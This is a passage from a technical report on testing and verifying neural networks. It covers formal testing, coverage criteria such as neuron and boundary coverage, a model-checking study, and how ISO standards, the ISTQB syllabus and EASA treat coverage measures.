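Testing can also be combined with verification. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, calls methods that include formally verifiable steps "formal testing". One such step is verification in the neighbourhood of a test input. For images, this is usually more practical than verifying the whole input space, because most of that space is random noise, on which nobody expects the safety property to hold. DeepConcolic is an example of formal testing because it solves linear programs to find a new test close to an existing one.

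Proofs also combine well with random sampling. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 pictures at random and a verifier proves that the network is robust around each one. By the same calculation as before, the network is then robust around at least 99.9% of pictures from that source, at 95% confidence. The tester has to count any picture that the verifier can't settle as a failure. The result applies to untested pictures and doesn't depend on a coverage score. The method needs a verifier that can handle the network, which is often still the obstacle for large image classifiers.

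*Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (2019) used one tool, ESBMC-GPU, for both coverage and verification. ESBMC-GPU is a model checker for code written for graphics cards, and it analyzes all the ways a program can run up to some limit. The researchers first used it to check whether a set of images covered at least 80% of a network's neurons under sign-sign coverage and three related criteria. The images fell short on all four. Checking a set of 200 images took about 20 minutes on average. The researchers then used the tool to look for adversarial cases among changes to an image within a set distance.

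The coverage half gains little from the model checker. The images are fixed, so an ordinary program could run them and count the neurons they cover. The two halves also work separately, because the tool didn't generate tests for the neurons that the images missed. A closer combination would use the coverage report to decide where to verify next, for example around the few inputs that activate a rarely used neuron. That would at least direct computationally demanding proofs to parts of the network that ordinary tests seldom reach, although a rarely used neuron isn't necessarily dangerous.

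*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* notes that formal testing methods can be costly to fit into a testing process and that even partial properties to verify are hard to find.

### What standards and regulators say

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (ISO, 2020) is a technical report on testing AI systems that gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its chapter on neural networks defines six coverage measures (neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage) and includes a short clause on how effective they are. The 2020 edition was still current in June 2026, when ISO's catalogue showed it at the end of a review.

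Johner Institute's *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software*, a review by a medical-software consultancy, criticises the document for giving each measure only a couple of sentences and not explaining how valid it is for different kinds of data or network. It also objects to the rule that a neuron is active when its output is above zero, which suits ReLU neurons but not sigmoid ones. A company that quoted a coverage score under this document would be following a published definition, but would still have to argue that the score matters.

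iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* summarises ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a 2025 technical specification for testing AI systems in general. The specification's test design techniques include data quality tests, model tests for performance and robustness, and coverage measures.

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *CTAI Syllabus v2.0* (April 2026) recommends coverage as a supplement to other methods and warns against relying on it. The syllabus sets out what candidates for the board's AI testing certificate must know, including how to describe NC, KMNC and NBC. It considers these measures helpful mainly because they reveal untested parts of a model, which testers can then exercise with new inputs. But it says coverage alone doesn't guarantee that a network will handle real-world variation, because a network can activate the right neurons for the wrong reasons.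 It tells testers to use other techniques as well, such as adversarial testing and metamorphic testing, which checks that related inputs get suitably related outputs. It also describes commercial tools for these coverage measures as limited.

Its definition of NBC also differs from the original. Ma and colleagues count the regions above and below each neuron's training range separately, whereas ISTQB counts a neuron as covered if it leaves the range on either side. For the earlier neuron, with a training range of 0 to 10 and tests at 1, 3 and 12, NBC is 50% under the original definition and 100% under the syllabus. Anyone comparing two reported scores needs to know which definition was used for each.

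The syllabus gives more weight to statistical testing. It says that a test suite must be large enough to give statistically significant results and that testers should draw it from the data the system will meet in operation. English exams for the previous version of the certificate end on 21 April 2027, according to ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI Testing* page.

In aviation, Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work together with them (Level 2). EASA describes the paper's foundations as learning assurance, explainability and ethics-based assessment. Learning assurance is the closest of these to testing, because it concerns the process that produces a trained model. In November 2025 the agency followed the paper with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness,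 written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA takes no position on neuron coverage in either description, so they give a developer no basis for citing the agency for or against it. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.
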